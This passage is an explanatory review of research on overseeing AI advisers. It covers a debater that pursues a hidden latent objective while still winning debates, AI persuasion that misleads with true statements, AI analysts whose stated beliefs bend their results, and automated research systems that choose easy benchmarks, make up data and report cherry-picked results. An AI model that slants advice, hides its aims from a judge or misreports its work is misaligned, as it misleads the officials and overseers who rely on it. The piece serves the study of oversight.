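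The official with the tutoring report isn't in that position, because she never thought about tutor supply. Competition between advisers isn't generally enough for someone like her either. But Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can reduce or even eliminate her need for prior knowledge and suspicion if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. This is encouraging for debate, which gives the two sides exactly opposite rewards.

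Competition can also reduce what people learn. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) gives an example with two drug companies. Each drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective for any given patient. Half of the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half do so only if that drug is more than 50% likely to be highly effective for them. Each company can either let all patients find out how well its drug would work for them or reveal nothing.

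| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 reveals nothing** | Each sells to 25% of patients | Company 1 sells to 40%, company 2 to 20% |
| **Company 1 reveals** | Company 1 sells to 20%, company 2 to 40% | Each sells to 34% |

Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximise joint sales, they would reveal everything. The result changes if each company can also test its rival's drug, because it would gladly publish what it found.

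Gentzkow and Kamenica turn this into a general condition. They call a situation Blackwell-connected if, whatever the other advisers do, each adviser can on its own produce any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. Competition then can't leave the minister less informed than collusion would, whatever the advisers' interests. Without the condition, competition can leave the minister less informed when the advisers have certain interests.

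A debate about the tutoring report roughly meets the condition if B can open every dataset that A used and run its own analyses, but not if A used confidential pupil records that B can't see. If one adviser had evidence only about tutoring and the other only about smaller classes, the debate would be more like the drug example. Adding rivals can help in some cases like this. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), similar advisers compete by disclosing information about the quality of their own proposals. Each discloses more as the number of advisers grows, but they disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many advisers.

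The theory also assumes that advisers can reveal information without spending money or effort, and that they all decide what to reveal at the same time. If they take turns, each may withhold information for fear of what the others would reveal in reply. This problem should matter less in a zero-sum debate where both sides have the same evidence, because the side that would gain from the whole exchange could start it.

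A bigger problem for debate is that the theory assumes extra material never hurts the minister, because reading takes her no time or effort. The official has limited time, so a debater could hide the shortage of tutors among many accurate statistics. Debate limits the number and length of statements, which helps, but this also restricts how much B can reveal.

### A second aim in a winning argument

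The debaters' rewards are opposed only on the question under debate. If A also wants the official to think well of a software company, B loses nothing by letting A promote it, as long as this doesn't affect who wins. Holland and colleagues study this gap in a framework called strategic interactive oversight. They separate a debater's task objective, such as winning, from its latent objective, which is anything else it might want from the exchange. In their threat model, the debater pursues the latent objective while keeping its chance of winning above an acceptable level.

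In their example, a debater proving that a bridge is unsafe can choose evidence that points to neglected maintenance, although nobody asked about the cause. In a debate about whether tutoring can raise scores, A could similarly cite only successful trials that used one company's software. The official would reach the right answer but might also conclude that the software was responsible.

Even a neutral choice between right answers can give the official information beyond the answer itself. Suppose she asks for one tutoring trial in which pupils gained a lot, and nine of the twelve such trials took place in cities. An adviser that picks at random will name a city trial 75% of the time, which tells her a little about where tutoring has succeeded. An adviser that favoured rural trials would give her a different impression without giving a wrong answer.

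Holland and colleagues prove their main result for doubly-efficient debate with partly random human answers. In that protocol, A states a probability at each step, and B can object if it is too far off. Both estimate these probabilities from samples, so their estimates differ slightly even when both are honest, and the rules have to allow for small differences. A bias in A's stated probabilities is within this allowance if it is below 1/(16d), where d is 150K rounded up, and it barely affects A's chance of winning against an honest B. As before, K measures how strongly small shifts in people's answers affect the final result. With K = 1, the limit is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points.

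Such a bias is invisible in one round but can add up if it always leans the same way. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time will produce about one extra head in 100 tosses, which is far less than the usual random variation of about five. In a million tosses it will produce about 10,000 extra heads, compared with a variation of about 500. The theorem says that the information disclosed grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the bias, until it approaches everything there was to disclose. Halving the bias therefore means that the same disclosure takes four times as many rounds. (The paper's discussion describes the growth as proportional to the bias itself, which doesn't match the theorem.)

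With a bias of 1/2,400, the number of rounds times the square of the bias reaches 1 only after 5.76 million rounds. This is a rough guide because the theorem leaves out constant factors, but it suggests that a debate short enough for an official to read would disclose very little in this way. A debater has much more freedom when it chooses which true arguments to make in ordinary language. The bridge example is about that freedom, which the theorem doesn't measure.

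As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let B object to a bias that persists over the last W rounds, even if no single round breaks the rules. An honest A still wins at least 3/5 of the time when its claim is true, while an A with a steady bias of at least 1/(d√W) wins at most 1 time in 150. A longer window extends this guarantee to smaller biases, but it must be longer than 256 rounds to cover any bias below 1/(16d). The judge also has to compare A's estimates with human judgement across the whole window instead of at one step. The guarantee covers only the strategy that the researchers studied.

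Their measure is also about disclosure. It measures how much someone who sees everything the judge sees of the debate could learn about the hidden matter, even if the official notices nothing or misreads it. Holland and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could instead measure how close the judge's beliefs come to a target chosen by the debater. That would be closer to the ministry's worry, but it would require experiments on how people's beliefs change.

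### One official questioning one adviser

An official will often have a single adviser and no opponent to challenge it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out when she can still rely on her own questions. She doesn't need to know how the adviser reached its answer, and its explanation might not be truthful. She asks for details, checks them, and accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed. She rejects it as soon as a check fails, or if she runs out of time first.

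A check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, however the adviser answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that supposedly has no clashes. The organiser lists all the requirements in advance, picks one at random and checks it against the original records. If the list has 100 requirements and one is broken, each check has a 1% chance of finding it. Clarifying questions don't count as evidence, though they may help the organiser decide what to check next.

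The official can make mistakes too. Suppose she carries out each check correctly with probability c, and a correct check exposes a false claim with probability r. A false claim then passes each check with a probability of at most 1 − cr. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, she needs enough checks to bring the product of these probabilities below that level. But every extra check gives her another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

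The table applies their formulas to three kinds of claim, assuming that the adviser always supplies the details she needs. Each percentage is the guaranteed chance that she accepts a true claim.

| Claim | Chance that a correct check exposes it, if false | Checks needed if she gets 90% right | Checks needed if she gets 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A schedule meets 100 requirements | 1% | 332 (almost 0%) | 302 (5%) |
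| Most of 120 studies support tutoring (the adviser lists 80 that do) | 25% | 12 (28%) | 11 (90%) |
| A calculation is right, using a test that catches any error half the time | 50% | 6 (53%) | 5 (95%) |

Random checks are a poor way to review the schedule, since checking all 100 requirements once would take less work. They work better when it takes many errors to make the claim false, or when one test can detect an error anywhere. For example, if no more than half of the 120 studies support tutoring, at least 20 of the 80 on the adviser's list must be wrong. The official can also follow up on anything suspicious if she keeps a fixed share of her questions random. If half of them are random, checking the claim about the studies at 99% accuracy would take 23 rounds instead of 11.

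The reviewer has to be accurate whatever the adviser writes. Average accuracy in other reviews isn't enough, because an adviser could give accurate answers in a form that is hard to check. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested whether people can meet this condition. Their comparison of five small checks with one complete check of a calculation also depends on how difficult each check is assumed to be. The small checks come out ahead under one assumed value, but if the complete check is assumed to be half as difficult, it meets both targets too.

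The claim also has to be definitely true or false and stay fixed during the review. "Most of these 120 studies support tutoring" could qualify once the ministry has defined support, but "the ministry should fund tutoring" doesn't, because Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements. If the adviser revises its report after a failed check, the review has to start again, and the 5% limit applies to each review separately. An adviser that submitted 20 false versions could get at least one accepted about 64% of the time, if each had an independent 5% chance of acceptance.

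Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a second AI model questioned the first. The second model had no prescribed checks or acceptance threshold, so the results provide little evidence about the theorems. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of the larger Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers without a revision, and 15% of its wrong ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6% of cases, and in 9% when they also told Sonnet that it faced a smaller model.

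On 513 harder questions from the test set Humanity's Last Exam, the same judge accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 questioned by Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better, with 73% of correct answers and 37% of wrong ones accepted. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and questioned only those it partly understood.

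## Experiments on how AI advice changes people's judgements

In theory, an adviser that reports only true facts can still steer a decision. Experiments can show how much this happens with real people and AI systems. In one of the closest tests, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for or against conspiracy theories.

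### Misleading people with true claims

Each participant, an American adult, named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. They then chatted for about five minutes with GPT-4o, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and rated their confidence again. In one experiment, the researchers told the model to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories as false, so when the model argued for a theory, it usually had to defend a false claim using only true statements.

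It still raised people's belief by 4.6 points on average. The table compares this with two experiments in which the model was allowed to invent evidence. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each estimate is.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
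|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, could invent evidence | 1,092 | 13.6 points (12.2 to 15.1) | 12.1 points (10.1 to 14.1) | 26.5% |
| Standard, could invent evidence | 814 | 11.9 points (10.3 to 13.4) | 12.9 points (10.8 to 15.0) | 22.8% |
| Standard, only accurate claims | 818 | 4.6 points (2.5 to 6.6) | 11.0 points (8.7 to 13.3) | 5.9% |

The instruction to be accurate cut the misleading effect by more than half and barely changed the model's ability to talk people out of a theory. But some of that drop came from the about 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory and often argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as that of the standard version, which could invent evidence. The 64% figure is probably more relevant than the overall drop to a ministry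 whose adviser is willing to argue for tutoring.

The model made a few false claims despite the instruction, and these may have caused some of the effect. But the most accurate quarter of these conversations still raised belief by 5.1 points. Costello and colleagues think the model was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. It could select suggestive facts, leave out the context, or put two true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

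Checking claims separately misses this because the false part is the conclusion, which the model can leave unstated for the reader to infer. In the tutoring report, a fact-checker would confirm the four-month gain among pupils who attended most sessions, but the official might still expect the same gain for all one million pupils. Catching this mistake requires checking what the report omits and whether its facts support the conclusion.

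False claims were easier to undo. After the first experiment, a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims participants had heard, and their belief in the theory fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. A correction like this has much less to rebut if nearly every claim was true. Participants also seemed to notice little wrong. In the same experiment, they rated the model that argued for the theory as about as unbiased as the one that argued against it, and they rated its arguments as stronger.

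The researchers didn't preregister their analysis of the accuracy experiment. They also recruited its participants separately, so comparisons between rows of the table are less reliable than comparisons within a row. They chose undecided people, who may be easier to persuade than an official with a settled view.

A fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, tested newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Belief in the theories rose by 23.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 20.9 with Grok 4 and 16.1 with Gemini 3 Pro. Claude was at least as persuasive as Grok, though 41% of its claims were false compared with 82% of Grok's. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points, so the effect depends heavily on how the developer has trained the model.

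People were more careful about what they would say in public. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the chat. When the AI argued against a theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for a theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, which could have been due to chance. An official who has to sign a report may be similarly careful, but the experiment didn't test that.

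### More claims, more persuasion

In a larger set of experiments on policy questions, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

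| Human persuaders | Change in agreement after talking to them | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 points (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 points (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 points (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7) |
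| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 points (4.3 to 7.5) |

The changes are measured against people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. To help the debaters, the researchers let them choose the policies, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and had them compete for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

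AI's lead seems to come mostly from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, from −1.7 to 1.6). These limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. This is a correlation across only 13 groups, so it doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. But participants were bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

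Wen and colleagues found a similar weakness in 2024. Raters accepted more wrong answers from a model after it was trained on human approval, even though their only task was to find the right answer and nobody had told the model to persuade them. People also missed errors in the newer experiments, where the AI was told to persuade and participants weren't asked to check anything. A forty-page report can contain far more than 37 claims, so a page limit might reduce the adviser's influence on the official, but it would also reduce how much useful information the adviser could give her.

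In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21p (17p to 26p), compared with 7p (2p to 12p) for professional canvassers who knew the charity well.

Most of the influence faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 2,782 re-rated the policies, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation. This fading wouldn't help the ministry much if the official signs the report in the week she reads it.

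### When the AI isn't trying to persuade

The AI systems in these experiments were instructed to persuade people, which isn't how most people use AI for politics. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 4.30 million publicly available conversations with chatbots and found political content in 3.9% of them. In those conversations, users mostly wanted information, drafts or help with documents. The ministry's request for a report on tutoring is more like these uses than a debate with a stranger.

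Experiments with ordinary advice have found weaker effects. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, another person or nobody. Participants found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, but they gave similar amounts in all three conditions. Claude had raised donations when told to, and that instruction may explain the difference, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

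*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 participants who each completed ten of thirty decision tasks. Some had no AI, some chatted with an ordinary model and some chatted with a model instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary model tended to side with people's first inclination in every task, yet people's choices became less polarised on average after talking to it. Perhaps the information in its answers mattered more than its agreement. But the average could hide tasks where people became more extreme, and less polarised choices aren't necessarily better.

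The wording of the advice also matters. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading AI responses written with different levels of detail and confidence. Beliefs changed most after detailed responses with medium confidence. Very confident responses also changed how strongly people held their views, but led fewer people to switch sides. The statement "trials show that tutoring can work" might therefore persuade a sceptical official more easily than "tutoring certainly works".

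### Two AI advisers that disagree

Officials may also get a recommendation from one AI system and ask another for a second opinion. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports an experiment on this in which 69 participants on a university course played city managers in an online game. In each of 32 rounds they forecast a number, such as how many applications a grant programme would receive, then saw advice and could revise their forecast. A label attributed the advice to the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had fixed all the numbers in advance.

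The researchers estimated how much weight people gave to each input. When participants had one adviser, they gave the advice 65% of the weight if it came from the city's AI (42% to 79%), and 55% if it came from the personal AI (36% to 70%) or the human expert (37% to 71%). These ranges overlap a lot. Another measure of reliance reverses the order, with the human expert at 44%, the personal AI at 41% and the city's AI at 38%. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that people trusted one source more than another. When both AI systems gave advice, participants put 35% of the weight on their own first forecast, 37% on the city's AI and 28% on the personal AI.

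In some rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They got the advice in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% of rounds with a ten-character code, and 20 of the 69 participants never got it. Everyone did the rounds in the same order, so the longer code may not be the only reason for the drop.

Liu and Sinchaisri also tried having the city's AI cancel out the personal AI's mistakes. Suppose the right answer is 500, the personal AI forecasts 600 and a participant's first guess is 550. With the weights above, if the city's AI truthfully forecasts 500, the participant's final forecast is about 546. If it forecasts 400 instead, the final forecast is about 509. In the experiment, this policy reduced the average error compared with unadjusted advice but didn't eliminate it.

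The trick depends on people seeing both recommendations. If the same participant saw only the city's AI, its false figure of 400 would lead to a forecast of about 453, while a truthful 500 would lead to about 518, much closer to the right answer. More worryingly, an adviser that developers reward only for good final decisions could learn to give false numbers whenever it expects a rival to be wrong.

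### Warnings

A ministry could warn its staff that AI systems may try to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested this kind of warning in two experiments on 3,208 Americans. Before chatting with a model instructed to change their views, some participants read a short general warning that developers or users can prompt AI systems to persuade, and that such systems may present information selectively. In the second experiment, a third group also read which side the AI would argue for.

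| Experiment | Warning | Change in the AI's effect, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Housing policy, 1,992 people, GPT-4.1 | General | −1.8 (−2.9 to −0.7) |
| Fifteen political topics, 1,216 people, Grok 4.5 | General | −3.2 (−6.5 to 0.04) |
| The same | General, plus the side the AI would take | −3.5 (−6.9 to −0.1) |

Taken together, the warnings cut the change in people's views by 48% (37% to 59%). Naming the AI's side made no detectable difference, though the ranges in the second experiment are too wide to rule out a modest one. The warnings didn't significantly lower people's general trust in AI.

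It isn't clear that a warned reader judges advice any better. The AI argued against most participants' starting positions on questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so the experiments couldn't show whether people resisted only the bad arguments or all of them. An official who discounts all AI advice by half would be less misled by the slanted tutoring report, but she would also lose half the benefit of an accurate one. Orchinik and Rand say that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. Their paper hasn't yet been peer reviewed.

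### AI judges can be misled too

Scalable oversight often uses a language model as the judge, and a warning for human readers wouldn't protect that model. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, arranged true social media posts to suggest rumours the posts didn't establish. Most of the models they tested often accepted the rumours. In one case, posts placed a police officer at the start of an attack and later reported his death, and a model concluded that he was the first victim.

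Neither a majority vote among several models nor a further model that read both the posts and the first models' reports solved the problem. Models that fill the same gap in the same way produce correlated evidence, so their agreement adds little. A separate program that checked whether any single post directly supported the conclusion did help. That check would be harder to use on the tutoring report, because good policy conclusions usually depend on combining several pieces of evidence.

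### How little is known about officials

Nearly all the people in these experiments were members of the public or students, and most spent minutes with the AI. The official has days, colleagues and a budget, so she could look up the eight large trials or ask the treasury to read the report. This might make her harder to mislead, but a team that works from the same slanted report could end up more confident in it. Experiments on individuals in short chats can't show which effect is larger.

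Some earlier research on algorithmic advice did include officials. In three experiments, people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. One experiment, with 904 citizens, found that people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Another tested 1,345 civil servants soon after a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, in which public authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. These results may not apply to the tutoring report, because an official can question a chatbot and read its arguments but can't do either with a numerical prediction.

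Two studies from 2026 looked at settings closer to modern AI use in government, but didn't measure AI's effect on decisions. The Joint Research Centre (2026), the European Commission's research service, carried out 31 interviews in eight public administrations. Civil servants described using AI to draft emails and summarise reports, often with commercial tools outside official channels. If a ministry doesn't know that its staff used an AI adviser, it can't warn them or check the advice.

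*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested six AI models on real law proposals from the Romanian parliament and scored their explanations by how closely they matched the official memoranda. No legislator used the explanations to make a decision. Matching the memorandum is also a doubtful measure of good advice, since a model could score well by repeating any slant in it. A more useful experiment for the ministry would give each team of officials one of the two tutoring reports and a week to check it, then compare the decisions of teams that read different reports.

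## Experiments with AI analysts given the same data

The two tutoring reports used the same trials but counted different pupils, so one reported a gain of four months and the other a gain of one month. Which pupils to count is an analytic choice, meaning a defensible decision about data, measures or models that can change a study's result. Human researchers often make these choices differently. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same football data and asked whether referees show more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine didn't. Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test the same hypothesis about immigration and social policy, and the teams disagreed on whether the effect was positive or negative.

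One study with 164 finance teams took the equivalent of 27 years of work, according to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026). Gao and Xiao copied its design with AI analysts, which write and run their own statistical code, and finished in about 25 hours for $1,558.

### How much AI analysts disagree

Gao and Xiao had 150 AI analysts, all running on Claude models, test six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for a single American stock fund. For the hypothesis about trading volume, analysts that measured volume in dollars typically found it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it fell by 4.6% a year. Both measures are reasonable and both results can be correct, since people can spend more money on fewer shares when the price rises. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation in the analysts' estimates of volume.

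Sometimes a small technical choice determined the result. Many analysts measured market efficiency by calculating how strongly successive price changes correlated. Those that kept the correlation's plus or minus sign typically found that this measure fell by 0.6% a year, while those that dropped the sign found that it rose by 1.6%. The sign distinguishes trends from reversals, so dropping it treats both as inefficiency.

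The choice of model also affected which measure the analysts used. Of the analysts running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 87% used this kind of measure, while all those on Opus 4.6 used a different one. In an extra test with OpenAI models, 34 of 35 analysts measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude analysts. Someone who asked only the OpenAI analysts might never hear that volume had risen in dollars. All 150 Claude analysts fitted a trend line, and none tried a method that 58% of the human teams had used. The wording of the task may have encouraged this, but agreement among AI analysts may still not be independent evidence.

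Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave their analysts less freedom by telling them exactly which quantity to estimate. They used the football data, data from a trial of whether AI help slows programmers down, and American surveys on television news and political views. Four models produced 4,946 analyses. An AI auditor then read the full record of each and rejected a third of them, for example because the analyst had made up results or estimated the wrong quantity. Results still varied widely among the 3,303 that passed, and the estimated effect in the television data was positive in some analyses and negative in others.

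They also varied the instructions, telling some analysts that the hypothesis was probably false, others that it was true, and, in the most extreme version, to find as much support for it as they could. The share of analysts that concluded the hypothesis was supported was 34 percentage points higher under the most extreme instructions than under the most sceptical ones in the television data, and 66 points higher in the programming data. AI agents can therefore produce flawed research deliberately if someone tells them to. The auditor rejected 57% of the analyses from the most extreme instructions and 21% of those from the sceptical ones, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Simply calling the hypothesis likely or unlikely had a modest effect.

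### Opposing beliefs, opposing results

In an experiment with a different design, giving AI analysts opposing beliefs was enough to push them towards opposite conclusions. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) studied four questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how gut bacteria affect body weight. For each question, 20 analysts received a short paragraph stating one belief and 20 received one stating the opposing belief. All were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each analyst fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the 100 as its main finding.

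In all four fields, the results leaned towards the beliefs. For immigration, Miao and colleagues could compare the AI analysts with 42 human teams that had stated a view and analysed the same surveys. Each team had estimated how much a rise of one percentage point in immigrants' share of the population changes support for welfare. On average, teams that favoured immigration gave estimates 2.8 points higher than teams that opposed it. Among the AI analysts, the gap was 2.0 points. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which broke any real link with support for welfare, a gap of 0.8 points remained.

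The record of all 100 models shows that analysts with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round. Their results diverged as they reviewed what they had found and decided what to try next, and diverged further when they picked a main finding. For example, two analysts found almost the same small negative effect of immigration. The one that opposed immigration treated this as evidence, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and planned to adjust for them. That adjustment is standard practice, so a reader of the final report would have no reason to suspect that an unwelcome result had prompted it.

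Beliefs may have mattered more here than in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues because each analyst had to produce 100 results, and the instructions reminded it of its perspective before every round. It therefore had many chances to find a result that fit that perspective. An adviser's beliefs might matter less if it runs only one analysis, but running 100 is easy, since a complete run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

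### Which choices changed the immigration result

The immigration data come from surveys between 1985 and 2016 in which about 152,000 people in 46 countries said whether the government should provide things such as jobs, housing and health care. Miao and colleagues pooled the models from analysts with either belief or no belief, and kept the 4,392 that passed an AI review. In 71% of them, more immigration was associated with less support for welfare.

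The table shows how four choices changed the odds of the opposite, positive result. The last column gives the chance of a positive result if it would otherwise be 50%.

| Choice | Why an analyst might defend it | Odds of a positive result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure immigrants' share of the population | People may respond to the society they live in, whenever their neighbours arrived | × 0.11 | 10% |
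| Measure recent migration | People may notice new arrivals more than long-settled neighbours | × 5.3 | 84% |
| Compare all countries together | Immigration differs much more between countries than within one | × 1.4 | 58% |
| Compare each country with itself over time | This removes lasting differences between countries, such as their political history | × 0.75 | 43% |

Each of these choices is defensible, but together they can almost determine the result. If their effects simply multiply, an analyst that measures recent migration and compares all countries together has about an 88% chance of a positive result, while one that measures the population share and compares each country with itself has about an 8% chance. Analysts that favoured immigration used recent migration more often, and the population share less often, than those that opposed it.

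No single choice guaranteed a result, though. The analyst that blamed differences between countries for its negative result wanted to compare each country with itself. On average, that choice made a positive result slightly less likely. The analysts also had to choose which countries to include, which questions about welfare to use and what else to adjust for. Miao and colleagues trained a program to predict from a description of such choices whether a result would be positive or negative. Given one analysis of each kind, the program correctly identified the positive one about 92% of the time.

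### What reviewers could see

An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 main findings from the four fields. People with PhD-level training in statistics reviewed 40 of the findings, and a majority of the reviewers passed 31 of those. Like readers of a typical published paper, the reviewers saw a summary of the final method but not the other 99 models. They also often disagreed with each other (their agreement score was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so whether an analysis is defensible is partly a matter of opinion, even among specialists.

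Gao and Xiao tested whether reviews would bring their 150 analysts' estimates closer together. After reading written reviews by other AI systems, 42% of the analysts changed a measure, but they moved in no consistent direction and the spread of estimates barely changed. Gao and Xiao then showed the analysts the five top-rated reports. Among analysts that settled on the same kind of measure, the spread shrank by 80% to 99%.

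On trading volume, 87% of the analysts that had used dollars switched to shares after reading the reports, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao conclude that the analysts were mostly copying the reports rather than working out which measure was better. If several advisers agree on tutoring after reading each other's reports, the official should find out what each of them had concluded before reading them.

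### Flaws that the finished paper hides

Besides making debatable choices, an AI system can make mistakes that nobody would defend. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that carry out a whole research project and write the paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The projects were about machine learning, where researchers train a model on some data and test it on data it hasn't seen. Luo and colleagues invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems couldn't have come across it before. They looked for four flaws:

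- *Choosing easy benchmarks*, the datasets on which researchers test a method. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous scores, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five levels, up from 18% without the scores. Agent Laboratory usually just took the first four datasets on the list.
- *Data leakage*, which means letting a model learn from the test data. Neither system did this. But both sometimes used only part of the data or made up their own, without always mentioning it in the paper. In three runs The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy, although the researchers had put so many errors into the real data that no honest method should have exceeded 80%.
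- *Metric misuse*, or reporting whichever measure of success looks best. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of this either, though Agent Laboratory's choice depended heavily on which measure the instructions listed first.
- *Post-hoc selection*, which means running several experiments and reporting the one with the best test result. This inflates the result because the best score is partly luck. The researchers took five finished experiments and reversed the order of their test scores, so that the weakest one seemed the best. The AI Scientist v2 then picked it 49% of the time, up from never. Agent Laboratory picked it 10% of the time, up from 1%.

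Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI auditor could catch these flaws. For each flaw, they gave the auditor 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. The auditor judged each project once from the paper alone and once with the code and the logs, which record each step of the work. Accuracy is the share of projects it classified correctly, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Flawed projects caught with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged with logs and code |
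|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |

The paper alone was almost useless to this auditor. The code helped because it shows directly whether the test data ended up in the training data, and the logs helped because they include the experiments the paper leaves out.

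Even with this help, the auditor raised many false alarms. If 10 out of 100 projects leaked data, it would catch about 8 of them but also flag about 20 of the 90 sound ones, so someone would have to check all 28. The researchers also had to plant the rarer flaws, including data leakage, by hand and edit the logs to match. The results therefore provide little evidence about flaws that never show up in a log or that a system tries to hide. No human reviewers took part. The auditor ran on a 2025 version of Gemini Flash, so a newer model might do better.

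Logs help less with analytic choices. As with process supervision, the official could see which methods of counting pupils the adviser had left out of its report, but she would still have to decide which method suits a national programme.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

The ministry could instead write down the analysis plan before anyone sees a result, but the plan would need a lot of detail. Bertran and colleagues told their analysts which quantity to estimate, and the results still varied. In one extra test, Miao and colleagues also prescribed how to measure both immigration and support for welfare, and still found a similar gap between analysts with opposing beliefs.

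A fuller plan can narrow the spread much more. Bertran and colleagues gave some AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it where they saw a good reason. These analysts' estimates clustered around the team's original result. For tutoring, the plan might be to count every pupil offered a place, include all twenty trials and give more weight to the larger ones. The adviser couldn't switch to the four-month figure because it looked better. But a plan that picks one of several defensible analyses also hides how much the answer depends on that choice.

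A plan is also less useful if its author already knows the results. An adviser that has the data could fit 100 models and then write a plan for the one it preferred, so the ministry should settle the plan before handing over any data. Even that may not be enough for published trials, because the adviser may have read about them in training. In early runs by Bertran and colleagues, some AI analysts repeated published findings from memory instead of analysing the data they were given. A new tutoring trial would avoid this problem, since nobody would have its results when the ministry wrote the plan.

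### Running many analyses and reporting the spread

Since analyses now take so little effort, the adviser could run all the defensible ones and give the full range of results. In a report on tutoring, it might then write that pupils gained between one and four months, depending mostly on which pupils the analyst counts.

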